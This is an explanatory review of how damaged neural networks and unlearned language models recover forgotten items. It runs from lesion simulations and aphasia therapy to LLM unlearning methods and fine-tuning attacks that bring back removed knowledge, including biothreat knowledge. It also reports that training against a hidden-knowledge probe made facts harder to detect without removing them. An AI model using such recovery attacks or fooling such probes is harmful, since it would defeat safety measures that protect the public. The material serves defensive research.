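The closest thing to a direct test of random change also comes from research on ordinary forgetting. When Palit and colleagues edited a language model's weight changes, removing a random direction had no effect, while removing the top direction restored most of the lost facts. The recovery they saw during training on new facts alone was also directed, because it happened as training withdrew the common shift.

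## Can we predict which lost items will return?

Two damaged networks can make the same number of mistakes on the same words and still respond very differently to retraining. Plaut showed this in 1992 with a reading network that Hinton and Shallice had built to model reading disorders. How far recovery spread depended on where he had damaged the network. Later researchers tried other predictors, such as which words were chosen for retraining and whether unlearned language models still held traces of the missing answers. Some of these predict fairly well how much a network will recover, or which groups of items will benefit, but predicting whether a single fact will return has proved much harder.

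### The same words, damaged in two places

The network mapped the spellings of 40 short words to their meanings. Letter units fed a layer of intermediate units, which fed 68 units that represented features of meaning. The meaning units also exchanged signals with clean-up units, which turned a roughly correct meaning into the exact one.

Plaut removed either 30 per cent of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units, or half of the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units. Either lesion left the network able to read only about 20 per cent of the words. He retrained it on 20 words for 50 passes and tested it on the other 20, then swapped the two halves and started again. He averaged the results over 20 random lesions of each kind.

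After the damage near the meaning units, accuracy on the retrained words exceeded 90 per cent within 20 passes, and accuracy on the untreated words rose from 20 to 68 per cent. After the damage near the letter units, the retrained words needed more than 40 passes to reach 90 per cent, and the untreated words did not improve. When Plaut damaged the connections between the intermediate units and the meaning units, the untreated words gained 24 per cent as much as the retrained ones, compared with 61 per cent after the damage to the clean-up connections.

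Most of the improvement on words left out of retraining was probably recovered memory, though Plaut calls it generalisation. Spelling gives no clue to meaning, so a network that had never learned those words could hardly have read them.

In his explanation, spillover depends on how consistent the weight changes needed for different words are. The task as a whole is not systematic, because words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot", need not have similar meanings. But each stage of the network does a different part of the task, and some parts are more systematic than others. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a change that helps the network settle on "cat" will usually help it settle on "dog". The letter connections, however, must turn inputs organised by spelling into patterns organised by meaning, so a change there that helps with "cat" may just as easily make "cot"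 worse.

Plaut made this argument in words, but the gradient for a single layer of weights leads to the same conclusion. Let h be the activity that enters the layer for a given word, and δ the error signal on the other side. For words A and B, the product of the two gradients is

(h_A · h_B) × (δ_A · δ_B)

The first factor measures how similar the layer's inputs are, and the second measures how similar the required corrections are. In the clean-up stage, both factors are large for two words with related meanings. In the letter stage, similar spellings make the first factor large, but the second can be positive or negative. Gradient alignment for the same pair of items can therefore be high in one part of a network and close to zero in another.

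Hinton and Plaut had found spillover even between unrelated items after random noise. Plaut's lesions near the letter units had no such effect, possibly because they removed connections permanently. Every weight can return to its old value after noise, but after a lesion the surviving connections have to compensate for the missing ones. A solution that works for 20 words may then not work for the other 20 unless the stage is highly structured.

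The location of the damage may also have mattered in Hinton and Sejnowski's network. Retraining it on 18 of 20 words restored the other two, but retraining on 15 did not help the other five. They had added noise to the letter connections and the meaning connections at the same time, and the words' meanings were random, which gave neither stage much structure.

### Typical or atypical examples

If the choice of words affects spillover, a therapist could choose the ones that help most. Plaut tested this with 100 artificial words derived from a single prototype, a random pattern over 50 features of meaning. He made 50 typical words by redrawing each feature of the prototype with a probability of 0.1, and 50 atypical words by doing the same with a probability of 0.5. This makes a typical word differ from the prototype on 1.6 features on average, and an atypical word on 8. The spellings were random.

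He removed a quarter of the connections from the intermediate units to the meaning units, which reduced accuracy to 35.6 per cent, then retrained the network on half of either the typical or the atypical words. Retraining on atypical words produced more spillover overall, mainly because retraining on typical words made the network significantly worse at the atypical words he had left out.

Plaut compared the words to a scatter of points. The average of the outliers lies near the centre, so retraining on atypical words also helps the typical ones. But the average of the central points is far from any particular outlier. Retraining on typical words therefore pushes the network's answers towards the prototype, and an atypical word loses its distinguishing features.

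A network that had never learned the typical words would also move towards the prototype if it trained on atypical ones, so some of the benefit could be ordinary generalisation. But finding the prototype would not have been enough to get the typical words right, because Plaut counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right word better than any other, and two typical words differ on about three features. In a longer paper in 1996, Plaut reported both simulations again and suggested using atypical words as a counterintuitive strategy for therapy.

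In *The Role of Semantic Complexity in Treatment of Naming Deficits*, Kiran and Thompson (2003) tried the strategy with four stroke patients who had fluent aphasia, in which speech flows easily but the right words are often missing. The patients practised naming birds and vegetables and studied their features. Each category had eight typical, eight intermediate and eight atypical items. Patients who trained on atypical items also improved on the intermediate and typical ones, while those who trained on typical items did not improve on the others.

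Kiran and Thompson's explanation resembles Plaut's. Penguins and ostriches lay eggs and have beaks like other birds, but they also have features such as swimming and running, so together they cover more of the category. The result agrees well with the simulation, although four patients are too few to show how generally it holds.

### Patients who relearned half of their words

Plaut also wanted to explain why therapy spreads to untreated words in some patients but not in others. His main example was EE, who had brain damage from a fall. Coltheart and Byng helped EE to read again (*A treatment for surface dyslexia*, 1989). EE had particular difficulty getting from a written word to its meaning. The researchers chose 24 words containing "-ough", such as "cough", "through" and "bough", which are pronounced so irregularly that they are hard to read without recognising the word. EE studied 12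 of them with pictures as reminders, such as a tree drawn on the word "bough".

His score rose from 4 to 12 out of 12 on the treated words and from 1 to 7 on the untreated words. In a second study, Coltheart and Byng gave him 485 common words and randomly divided the 54 he misread into two halves. Therapy on one half raised his accuracy on those words from 44 to 100 per cent, and his accuracy on the other half rose from 44 to 85 per cent.

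EE's performance was stable before and after therapy, so time alone does not explain his improvement. In the first study, practice with the treated words may have taught him which pronunciations of "-ough" to try. That cannot explain the second study, which used common words in general. Neither study had a never-learned control, but EE had presumably known these words before his fall.

Other patients recovered more selectively. Plaut describes CCM, who relearned how to write pairs of words that sound alike, such as "right" and "write". CCM did not improve on untreated pairs, but did get better at writing 75 irregular words. Another patient, JB, practised reading such pairs and got better at reading untreated ones, but not at writing any of the pairs.

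In *Surface Dyslexia and Surface Dysgraphia*, Weekes and Coltheart (1996) treated one patient for both reading and spelling and found a similar contrast. The gains from the reading treatment partly spread to untreated words, but those from the spelling treatment did not. They also disputed a common inference in work with connectionist networks that such spreading shows the brain stores words in a distributed way.

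Plaut predicted that patients with damage close to the meaning stage would show considerable spillover, and patients with damage close to the letter stage little or none. He also proposed using the amount of spillover to locate the damage. Doing both is circular unless some other test shows where the damage is.

Pure alexia offers a possible test of the prediction. People with this disorder can no longer recognise written words at a glance and often have to read them letter by letter, which suggests damage near the visual input. In the group study *Reading therapy strengthens top–down connectivity in patients with pure alexia*, training improved reading of the practised words but not of untrained ones. This agrees with the prediction, though the training may also have differed from EE's in ways that limited its spread.

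### Why regular words helped more

Later simulations favoured typical items instead. In *Using computational, parallel distributed processing networks to model rehabilitation*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2005) used a network that converted spelling to pronunciation without representing meaning. After it had learned 2,998 one-syllable English words, they removed 60 per cent of its middle units, retrained it on 34 words and tested it on nearly all the rest. They averaged each result over 100 runs.

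Retraining on regular words, which follow the usual spelling rules, raised accuracy on the untrained words from about 5 per cent to about 55 per cent. Retraining on irregular words such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "mint", raised it to only 38 or 45 per cent, depending on the set, and accuracy then fell as retraining continued.

| Words used for retraining | Accuracy on other regular words | Accuracy on other irregular words |
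|---|---|---|
| Regular | nearly 60% | below 30% |
| Irregular | 40% | 38% |

Welbourne and Lambon Ralph give two reasons for the advantage of regular words. Regular words share the same links between spelling and sound, so learning one supports the others. They also greatly outnumber irregular words in English, so a small gain on each regular word can outweigh a larger gain on each irregular one.

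In both this network and Plaut's, retraining on typical items helped atypical items less than retraining on other atypical items did. The networks differed in how retraining on atypical items affected typical ones. Plaut's atypical words varied randomly around one prototype, so their differences from it tended to cancel out, leaving the prototype. In this network, an irregular spelling contradicts a rule that regular words need, and the 34 irregular words may not contain enough regular examples to offset the contradictions. Spillover therefore depends both on typicality and on whether the retraining words, taken together, produce the changes needed by the words left out of retraining.

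Even retraining on 34 invented words with regular spellings raised accuracy on untrained real words to 50 per cent. The network had never learned the invented words, so most of the gain came from repairing general rules rather than from memory of the retrained items. The experiment did not train a blank network on the same 34 words for comparison, so we can't tell how much of those rules the words could have taught from scratch.

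A second simulation added slow retraining on the whole vocabulary, to imitate natural recovery. In the best case, intensive practice on 34 words raised final accuracy from 57 to 69 per cent. The practice always helped more in the first half of the recovery than in the second. Invented words, which had worked well without the slow retraining, were now the least useful set because they did so little for irregular words. The best relearn set therefore depends partly on what else the network is learning.

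### Where a removed concept comes back

Researchers can also damage a chosen part of a language model. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, disabled the top half, and retrained the model on the original task. For comparison, they disabled the same number of neurons at random in one model, DistilGPT2.

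The table shows a standard accuracy score for all kinds of names, where 1 is perfect.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 passes of retraining | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

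Lo and colleagues concluded that models recover faster from losing neurons tied to a concept than from losing random ones. DistilGPT2 regained its original score sooner after the targeted removal, but it had far less to regain. In the first two passes, its score rose by 0.07 after targeted removal and by 0.11 after random removal. The comparison is weak evidence that the kind of damage affects the speed of recovery. Removing random neurons also did more harm, which casts doubt on whether the ranking had found the neurons that mattered most in this model.

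The evidence about where the concept returned is more informative. In DistilBERT, the last layer originally had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22 per cent. After targeted removal and retraining, its share was 9 per cent, and the layer two before it had the largest, at 20 per cent. Lo and colleagues report that random removal in DistilGPT2 shifted the concept towards the last layer instead. But their figures for the last layer of the undamaged model are 7 per cent in one comparison and 26 per cent in the other, so this contrast is uncertain.

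Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. For example, one neuron that responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, but they caution that the relation between old and new responses varies widely. The retraining data contained place names, so the experiment shows where a concept can be rebuilt but does not measure whether relearning spreads to held-out items.

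### Does the trace belong to a particular fact?

In Zhou's experiment with invented facts, a model learned a fact faster if it had previously learned and partly forgotten it. Zhou measured progress by the odds of the right answer against seven other plausible ones. Averaged over checks during the first 16 updates, retraining multiplied those odds by a factor about 1.19 times as large for previously learned facts as for facts whose name and answer the model had seen only separately.

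The model's current accuracy on previously learned facts was a poor guide to how much faster it would relearn them. Zhou measured this advantage at several points while the model trained on unrelated material. The performance gap between previously learned and never-learned facts varied more than twofold across these points, but the relearning advantage stayed almost the same.

These results are averages over 192 facts, so they do not show which facts will return when a model relearns others. Zhou cites concurrent work that comes closer to answering this.

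### A score that ranks models but not facts

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked for traces of missing answers inside unlearned models, then tested whether the traces predicted recovery. They used the invented authors from TOFU. Their score, J-Access, measures how close a missing name is to appearing in the model's output:

1. Give the model questions about forgotten authors that do not contain the authors' names, and keep only those for which it fails to produce any part of the name.
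2. Take the internal states in the middle and later layers. Multiply each by an average Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how changes in that layer affect a later one.
3. Pass the result through the model's output stage, which ranks every word or part of a word by how strongly the state supports it.
4. Count the name as accessible if any part of it ranks in the top ten for any of the states examined.
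5. Compare the share of accessible names, A, with the shares in the original model and in a model trained without the forgotten authors.

J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_never-learned) / (A_original − A_never-learned)

A score of 0 means the names are no more accessible than in a model that never saw them, and 1 means they are as accessible as before unlearning. If the shares were 50 per cent after unlearning, 20 per cent in the model that never saw the names and 70 per cent in the original, the score would be 0.6.

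Song and colleagues applied this test to 398 publicly available models made with eight unlearning methods. In 85 per cent of them, the names were more accessible than in the never-learned model, and the median score was 0.69. The median was 0.00 for NPO and 0.88 for RMU, but scores also varied widely among models made with the same method.

They then retrained selected models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the rest. To account for generalisation, they retrained the never-learned model in the same way and subtracted its apparent recovery rate from each unlearned model's.

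Models with higher scores tended to recover more facts (rank correlation 0.35) and to need fewer training steps to recover (−0.70). The score therefore predicted the speed of recovery better than its extent. It also helped compare models made with the same method, where its correlation with the extent of recovery was 0.45. This rose to 0.71 when the score also covered other important words from the answers. Among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, however, the correlation was only 0.18. This is a serious limitation because developers would most need a warning about those models.

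Song and colleagues took pairs of single facts in which only one later returned, and calculated how often a predictor scored that one higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accessibility was right 50 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the version, and the probability the model gave to the right answer before retraining did little better, at 58 per cent. Adding accessibility to the other predictors improved the result by only 0.02 percentage points.

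Their explanation is that unlearning blocks a retrieval pathway that many facts share. The score would then measure how far unlearning had displaced the whole pathway, while the course of retraining would largely determine which facts returned. Similarly, if unlearning hid every fact through the same displacement, the size of that displacement could predict how easily the model would recover, but not which facts would return.

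Single facts may also be more predictable than these tests suggest, because every predictor described a fact on its own. In Hinton and Plaut's analysis, the improvement in a held-out item depends on its own error, the retrained item's error, and the overlap between the two items. Yoon and colleagues found that the same forgotten names came back with one relearn set but not with another. Gradient alignment between each held-out fact and the relearn set would be a more promising predictor, but Song and colleagues did not measure it.

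Even a useful score may stop working if developers train models to improve it. When Song and colleagues added a penalty for accessibility during unlearning, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that later came back rose from 28 to 39 per cent. The training had made the names harder for the test to detect without removing the knowledge.

A second measure, depth, tests how thoroughly unlearning has removed the knowledge by replacing some of a model's internal states with others. A higher score means more thorough removal. Adding the penalty barely changed the depth score, which also distinguished between models with similar accessibility scores. A model unlearned by gradient difference had an accessibility score of 0.62, and the model without the penalty had 0.67, but 80 per cent of the first model's facts came back, compared with 28 per cent of the second's. Their depth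 scores were 0.34 and 0.75.

### The candidate predictors compared

The table separates predictions about a whole network, a group of items and a single fact.

| Predictor | Evidence | Level at which it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between inputs | Hinton and Plaut's formula agreed well with simulations of networks without a middle layer | Average spillover between groups of items |
| Gradient alignment | In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, the relearn set with better-aligned gradients restored more names | Groups of items; not yet tested on single facts |
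| Structure of the damaged stage | In Plaut's network, untreated words rose from 20 to 68 per cent after damage near meaning and did not improve after damage near the letters | Whole network; possibly whole patient |
| Typicality of the retrained items | Atypical items helped others more in the work of Plaut and of Kiran and Thompson; regular words helped more in that of Welbourne and Lambon Ralph | Groups of items, with a direction that depends on the task |
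| Internal accessibility | Song and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 with the extent of recovery and −0.70 with the steps needed | Whole model; close to chance for single facts |
| Earlier learning of the same fact | Zhou found faster relearning, with no detectable advantage from practice with a wrong answer | Single facts, on average; savings only |
| Return of the weights towards old values | Recovery varied with the size of the return in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* | Whole network, but only after retraining has begun |

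## When does retraining fail to bring back the rest?

If the explanation so far is right, retraining on some items should restore others only if the weights still hold something specific to the others, the damage has given both groups related errors, and the corrections reach the weights that the others use. In 2008, Stone and Jupp described a kind of forgetting that leaves much of the memory in the weights but breaks the relation between the two groups' errors.

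### Weights that shrink

In this model of forgetting, every weight is multiplied by the same factor r, between 0 and 1, so the weights go from w₀ to rw₀ and every output shrinks by the same factor. Stone and Jupp proved that relearning some of the items then makes performance on the others worse on average, if their targets are as likely to be negative as positive.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Item A switches on only the first input and has a target of 2. Item B switches on both inputs and has a target of 4 or −4, with equal probability. Decay then halves both weights, and we retrain the network on A alone.

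| | B's target is 4 | B's target is −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 2, 2 | 2, −6 |
| Weights after decay | 1, 1 | 1, −3 |
| B's output (squared error) | 2 (4) | −2 (4) |
| Weights after retraining on A | 2, 1 | 2, −3 |
| B's output (squared error) | 3 (1) | −1 (9) |

Retraining on A lowers B's squared error in one case and raises it by more in the other, so the average rises from 4 to 5.

Random noise has the opposite effect in the same network. Suppose the noise changes the two weights by v₁ and v₂. B's error is then v₁ + v₂, and retraining on A removes v₁. If the two changes are independent and equally large on average, B's expected squared error falls by half, whatever B's target is.

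After noise, the change to the shared weight contributes to both errors, so a correction that suits A tends to suit B. After decay, every output is too close to zero, and the direction of each error depends on the item's own target. If the targets are unrelated, the correction for A is as likely to push B the wrong way as the right way. If B's error is e and the push has size s, B's squared error rises on average from e² to e² + s², the mean of (e + s)² and (e − s)². Here e is 2 and s is 1, so it rises from 4 to 5.

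Stone and Jupp simulated the effect in a network with 100 inputs. The network learned 100 random items, its weights decayed, and it then relearned 50 of the items. As they predicted, relearning raised the error on the other 50 more when the weights had decayed further. Their formula gives an increase of about (1 − r)² per held-out item, where r is the fraction of the weights' original size that remains. When the weights have halved, the increase is 0.25, which doubles the error caused by the decay.

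In both columns of the table, retraining brings the weights closer to their original values, yet B gets worse on average. Moving the weights back towards their old values is therefore not enough to restore the held-out items. The 2007 theorems rule out this outcome only when the damage is unrelated to the held-out items. Decay doesn't meet that condition because it moves the weights along a line through w₀, which depends on every answer the network learned.

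The algebra also shows that retraining after decay changes the held-out error by exactly (1 − r)² times the change that the same relearn set would cause in a blank network. Retraining on A therefore has the same kind of effect as ordinary generalisation, only smaller. This can help if the targets have something in common. In the four-weight network near the start, where all three targets are positive, halving the weights and retraining on A would reduce the error on C from 1.5 to 0.17.

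Jupp and Stone (2008), in *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks*, calculated limits on how often relearning has the opposite of its usual effect under each of the two models of forgetting. If the weights drift randomly, the probability that relearning n₂ items harms the others is at most 4/n₂. If the weights fade, and the inputs and targets are normally distributed, the probability that relearning n₂ items helps n₁ held-out items is at most 12n₂ / ((n₁ − 3)(n₂ − 2)).

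| Items relearned and held out | Drift: probability of harm | Fading: probability of help |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | at most 8% | at most 27% |
| 500 and 500 | at most 0.8% | at most 2.4% |

The limit for drift doesn't depend on the number of weights. In a very large network, relearning 500 items will almost certainly help the others, though the improvement may be too small to notice.

Unlearning differs from shrinking a language model's weights, but the comparison suggests that if unlearning caused unrelated errors on different facts, retraining on some of them would do little to restore the others. Something similar may have happened when Plaut damaged a network near its letter units, since the corrections for different words often conflicted.

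### Training every forgotten question towards "No idea"

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) report some of the strongest resistance to recovery in a model that had learned the facts. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forget 100 facts about five historical topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. The answers are names, dates and places, which are hard to guess. They asked each question in many different ways and counted a fact as remembered if the model answered any version correctly. By this test, the original model knew 76 per cent of the facts.

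JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to the forgotten questions and to answer other questions as before. KL-Div also trains the model towards a fixed reply, but with a more common measure of error. The table shows the results of retraining the unlearned models for 600 updates, either on general-knowledge questions or on the retain set, whose questions are close in subject to the forgotten ones.

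| Method and unlearning steps | Facts recalled after unlearning | After retraining on general knowledge | After retraining on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL-Div, 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

In a stronger test, Singh and colleagues retrained the JensUn model on some of the forgotten facts themselves. After retraining on two of the five topics, it could answer 3 of the 60 questions on the other three after 200 updates, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The original model would have answered about 46 if it knew these three topics as well as the rest. In another experiment, they made the model unlearn only the 20 Salem questions. Retraining it on ten of them brought back one of the other ten.

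These direct measurements show little spillover. However, the researchers report this test only for JensUn, so it's unclear how much the same attack would recover after unlearning with other methods. The sample is also small, so 9 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 26 per cent.

### Why a bounded loss might go deeper

Gradient ascent puts no limit on how unlikely a forgotten answer should become. Used alone in this experiment, it left the model unable to answer any of the retained questions. JensUn instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are by comparing each with their average M:

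JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It can grow without limit, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2.

The two measures also push the model differently at the start. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next word of the refusal. Singh and colleagues proved that the total size of the push on the model's word scores is

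- 2(1 − q) with the KL divergence;
- q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

When q is 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. The term that protects other knowledge has no effect at the start, because the model has not yet changed. KL training therefore begins with a large change, while JensUn begins with a small one, so the protective term can take effect before the model has changed much.

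This argument explains why the model stays useful, but not directly why the knowledge stays lost. That is probably because training with a stable method can continue after the model has stopped answering. Between 200 and 400 steps, JensUn's score on the forgotten questions hardly changed, but recovery after retraining on the retain set fell from 23 to 3 per cent, so the extra steps evidently changed something the questions don't measure. Longer training didn't help gradient difference or KL-Div, however, so duration alone doesn't explain the result.

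JensUn's success fits poorly with the shared-damage account. On that account, training a model to give the same reply to every question should cause damage that a few examples can reverse, as Yoon and colleagues found with other refusal methods. KL-Div matches this prediction, unlike JensUn. Training on varied wordings, like the syntactic diversification described earlier, cannot explain the difference either, because every method in this comparison trained on five paraphrases of each question.

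JensUn may have taught the model to refuse individual questions rather than to refuse in general. Two results support this. The model refused or gave a broken answer in only 4.2 per cent of its responses to retained questions on neighbouring subjects. And retraining on half of the Salem questions did not bring back the other half, as it should have if one switch had hidden everything about Salem. The direct test would be to compare the damage from JensUn and KL-Div inside the model, but nobody has done this yet.

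Removing these 100 facts did little damage to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on retained questions fell from 60 to 56 per cent, and a judge rated the model's general responses almost as good as the original's. Removing knowledge of ten famous people from another model did more damage. Accuracy on direct questions about them fell from 79 to 6 per cent, but accuracy on related questions that the model should still have answered also fell, from 61 to 42 per cent. When the researchers doubled the number of people, 17 per cent of the answers they tried to remove remained. They tested relearning only on the historical facts.

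### A limit on forgetting is not enough

BLADE, from Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, also has a bounded loss but does not withstand relearning. It makes the model uncertain about each word of the forgotten text. For a vocabulary of V words and an uncertainty (entropy) of H, the loss on a word is

max(0, 0.7 log V − H)

Once the model's uncertainty about a word reaches 70 per cent of its maximum, the loss for that word is zero and training stops raising the uncertainty. Between these forgetting steps, the method repairs any harm to the model's performance on the retain set.

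Two standard jailbreak prompts drew out only 2 to 3 per cent of the forgotten answers about TOFU's invented authors. But when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned the models for one pass over the forget set, a combined score for forgetting and usefulness fell by an average of 69 per cent, which would take the average score from 0.82 to about 0.25. The score for PDU, a competing method, fell by 61 per cent.

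This test measures relearning of the forget set itself, not recovery of held-out facts, and uses a single run per setting. It also lacks a never-learned control, so part of the fall is probably ordinary learning.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that their method, BLADE, changes the model only just enough to remove the forgotten text from its outputs. That fits the comparison between 200 and 400 steps of JensUn. BLADE stops as soon as the model is uncertain enough about a word, whereas JensUn continued after the model had stopped answering.

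The way BLADE stores its changes may also make them easy to reverse. It leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small set of additional ones, which can alter each weight matrix along only 8 or 16 directions. Switching off the additional weights restores the original model, which the researchers present as an advantage for developers who want to undo a deletion. If a developer merges the two sets of weights, the changes still lie in those few directions. By the earlier reasoning, spillover should be likely if different facts share those directions, but confirming this would require a test on held-out facts.

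DareU, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, aims to make a model resemble one that never saw the data to be forgotten, rather than to make the old answers as unlikely as possible. A classifier estimates whose data a response came from, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for responses that the classifier does not trace to the people whose data the model should forget.

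DareU slowed relearning, but a model retrained without the data relearned even more slowly. That comparison is fair because the two started from similar scores, 0.41 for DareU and 0.38 for the retrained model, on a scale where the original model's answers scored 0.91. It suggests that DareU leaves some of the knowledge in the model. DareU's advantage over other methods is harder to judge, because the comparison plots gains from different starting points. Gradient ascent had reduced the score to zero, so that model had much more to regain. This test, too, used the forget set itself.

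DareU also reduced the score on retained answers from 0.90 to 0.80. In one setting it took 471 seconds, compared with 1,224 seconds for retraining without the data.

### Weights that never held the facts

Spillover requires that the weights still hold the facts, and filtering the training data keeps the model from learning them in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to let some of the harmless documents back in during the final stage.

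O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models' resistance was substantial and lasted more than ten times as long as that of the best defences added after training. The researchers report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo earlier methods.

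This experiment does not measure spillover in the usual sense, because the filtered model had not lost a set of facts that the researchers could divide into relearned and held-out parts. Its retraining text covered the same subject as the test, so the attack could teach the answers directly. The filtered model is in effect the never-learned control from the earlier experiments. Its slow progress shows how much training an attacker needs when the model has little or no memory to recover, which is the standard an unlearning method would have to match.

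The filter may also miss relevant documents, so some of the knowledge could remain. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50 per cent on the biology questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent, so even that model had limited knowledge. A more capable model might learn the missing material faster.

O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation for training. The main drawback is that a developer must choose what to leave out before training begins, so filtering cannot be used to meet a later request for deletion. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt. Combining filtering with a method that disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful text helped prevent this, but no defence they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning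 and supplied information.

Distillation trains a new network, starting from fresh weights, to imitate one that has already been trained, so the new network receives only what the old one's outputs convey. In Kodama and colleagues' small logic networks, distillation nearly eliminated spillover. The fresh weights seem to matter more than the imitation. Lee and colleagues trained an existing model to behave as if it had never had a capability, and it still relearned that capability faster than a model that had never had it.

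Distillation can still pass on hidden knowledge if the outputs reveal it. For example, the network that answers "Toyota" still ranks Ulaanbaatar second for Mongolia, and a new network that copied all its scores would learn that ranking too. Kodama and colleagues avoided this by leaving out examples of the unwanted clause. This would be harder with a language model, because the same fact can appear in many kinds of text, and training a fresh copy of a large model would be expensive.

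### Training against recovery

Some methods leave the old weights in place and try to stop later training from moving them back. They try to weaken the link between the correction that retraining makes for the relearn set and the damage that unlearning did to everything else. The best result described so far is from ILU, which largely prevented recovery when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unrelated tasks. Their experiment measured recovery on material absent from the retraining, but the retraining was not designed as an attack.

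Sharpness-aware minimisation has a similar purpose. At each step, it finds a small change to the weights that would most undo the unlearning, then adjusts the model so that this change would undo less of it. Singh and colleagues combined it with NPO and tested it on their historical facts. The model recalled 15 per cent of the facts after unlearning and 58 per cent after retraining, and its general responses were poor. The researchers say they could not get the method to work well on this dataset despite a small search over its settings, so the result shows that it is hard to apply, not that it always fails.

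Other methods train the model against a simulated attacker. O'Brien and colleagues did not test one of these, TAR, because it took a lot of compute and was delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made the model's language less fluent. They did test a related method that disturbs the model's internal activity during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge, then trains against the result. It was far less resistant to retraining than data filtering.

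A defence of this kind can also fail because it trains against too narrow an attack. When Song and colleagues penalised one sign of hidden knowledge, that sign weakened but more of the facts came back. Training against small changes to the weights or disturbances of internal activity may likewise prepare a model poorly for a long fine-tuning run.

### Does resistance last?

An unlearned model may seem to resist retraining only because the run was short. In the linear theory of Xiao and colleagues, retraining reverses damage faster along directions in which the model's activity varies more. If a short run reverses 90 per cent of the damage along a high-variance direction, it would reverse only about 2 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. A run 100 times as long would reverse 90 per cent there too. Moving the damage into low-variance directions would therefore delay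 recovery without preventing it.

The results for JensUn do not show whether its resistance is permanent. Recovery slowed between 600 and 1,000 updates, with the model regaining only one more answer, but had not clearly stopped. For the tests on general knowledge and the retain set, Singh and colleagues searched for the most effective number of updates but used a single learning rate. A different rate might recover more, so Deeb and Roger's search over several rates was a stricter test.

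Tests that use the forget set, or text on the same subject, also become less informative as retraining gets longer, because any capable model will eventually learn the answers. Independent held-out facts avoid this problem, but a long test should check them throughout the run, since their recovery can peak early and then fade.
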